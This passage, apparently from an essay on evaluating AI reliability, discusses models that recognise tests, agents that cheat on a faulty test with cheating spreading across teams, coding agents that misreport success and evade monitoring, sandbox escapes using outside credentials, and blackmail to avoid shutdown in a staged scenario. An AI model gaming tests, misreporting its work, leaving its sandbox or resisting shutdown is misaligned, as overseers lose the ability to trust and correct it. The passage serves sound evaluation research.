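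Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes a similar finding from researchers at Google DeepMind, that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a staged scenario as a puzzle. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

A test can make a model look better or worse than it is in use. In Anthropic's tests of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a model from other systems, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if it carries over to real work. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models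 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic admits this makes their behaviour in use harder to predict. The blogger cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for this effect.

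The tests are still somewhat useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that the models that respected warnings more often in Hsu and Arnesen's test also tended to do so in real use. A buyer could use such a test to choose between two models, even though it would give the wrong failure rate for both.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Even a system that doesn't recognise tests can behave differently in use, because people may use it in a setting that the tests left out. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when AI agents can see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand.

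Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it made its code return the wrong answer to pass the faulty test.

Agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they shared a record of submitted code, and the record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents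 with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Cheating also carried over to other problems. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record.

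Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The record in these networks didn't label any code as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was only 12%. On the networks' second problem, no agent cheated.

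These rates should not be applied to ordinary programming, where most tests are correct. Every problem had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Still, someone who tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have estimated its cheating rate on such problems at 7%, and could then have seen a rate of 94% in a team. The results also undermine the assumption that trials are independent. If one agent's cheating makes its neighbours cheat, 256 agents in a network provide much less evidence than 256 agents working separately.

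### Checking real work

Reliabilists can reply that people also behave better when watched. A restaurant kitchen is probably cleaner when the inspector has made an appointment, but we can still find out which restaurants are clean by inspecting them unannounced.

With AI systems, checkers can do even better, because they can choose what to check after the work is finished. The company could let its system process 10,000 invoices and then have a person examine 300 picked at random. Since nothing would mark out those 300 while the system was working, it could take special care over them only by taking the same care over every invoice, which is what the company wants. If all 300 were correct, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1%, and the bound would apply to real work rather than to a test.

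In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% included a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% included a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set of tests. The sessions weren't staged, so the rates don't depend on how agents behave in tests.

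Sampling works badly when the opportunity to do harm is rare. Suppose a system would misuse a company's bank details, but has access to them in only one task in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of including one such task, and the company would have to check about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Testers stage these situations because they can't wait for them to occur, but staged situations are probably among the easiest tests for a system to recognise. hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, notes that Claude Mythos Preview's clearest remarks about being tested came mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in ones that hinted at a test.

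Developers are trying to make staged situations more realistic. Anthropic has based some on transcripts of real work inside the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI warns that even a simulation built from real conversations can look artificial to a model if the simulated tools give inconsistent responses. It also expects that tests that seem realistic to one generation of models may not seem realistic to the next.

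Samples from real use don't help either if nobody can judge the outcome. A reviewer who can't tell good pension advice from bad would approve a sound chatbot's answers as often as those of one that gives good advice only in tests, so the likelihood ratio would again be 1.

People can sample real use only after they have started using a system. That is acceptable for invoices, which the company was going to check anyway, but much less so for a system whose first serious failure could kill people, because they might discover the problem only when the accident happens.

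### Looking inside the model

Studying a model's internals before anyone relies on the model might provide the missing evidence. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes a July 2026 study by Anthropic that used a staged scenario. Claude, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models had threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The researchers found patterns in its activations that corresponded to words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they switched those patterns off and reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

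The researchers had in effect stopped Sonnet 4.5 from recognising the scenario as a test, and the result suggests that its perfect record there depended partly on that recognition. The method can also produce reassuring results. Anthropic had tried something similar when it released Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased in some cases, but Transformer reported that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. So recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement, which ordinary test scores could not have shown.

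The best evidence that such methods work comes from a case where researchers already knew the right answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

A model's internals can also help people interpret its failures. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it knew it was breaking the rules. Ordinary mistakes are likely to be about as common in tests as in use, but knowing violations may depend more on whether the model expects anyone to notice.

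Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Business Standard, that methods for measuring test recognition are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If researchers switch off only some of the patterns involved, the rest will keep working and the model will look better behaved than it is. Switching patterns off can also make a model look worse than it is. A model without its normal sense of what is fictional differs from the model people use, and it might threaten blackmail when the normal model, facing a real executive, would not. Nayan and colleagues, whose work is also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so finding that a model recognises a test doesn't settle whether its behaviour will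 change.

How much an inspection should change the company's confidence depends on how accurate the inspection has been in the past. Suppose it raised an alarm for 70% of test-only systems and, mistakenly, for 10% of sound ones. If it found nothing wrong with the invoice system, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.3, or 3, and the company's odds that the system is sound would rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1. About five correct invoices in unannounced checks would raise the odds by the same amount. If the inspection raised an alarm, the ratio would be 0.1/0.7, and the odds would fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 7.

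Nobody yet knows the true percentages for current models. Measuring them requires systems known to behave a certain way only during tests, and the obvious way to get these is to train them deliberately, as Hua and colleagues did. Differences that arise by accident in ordinary training might be harder to find. For now, inspection seems better at exposing a problem than at ruling one out, because a method that finds nothing may have missed something.

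If inspections become good enough, they will be most valuable where sampling fails, such as when a system can reach bank details only once in 100,000 tasks. Reliabilists can consistently agree with Alvarado that a system's reliability depends on its internal features, and treat what researchers learn about those features as further evidence of how it will behave. The company would need good evidence that whatever made its system accurate in tests also operates when nobody is testing it, but it would not have to follow how the system processed each invoice.
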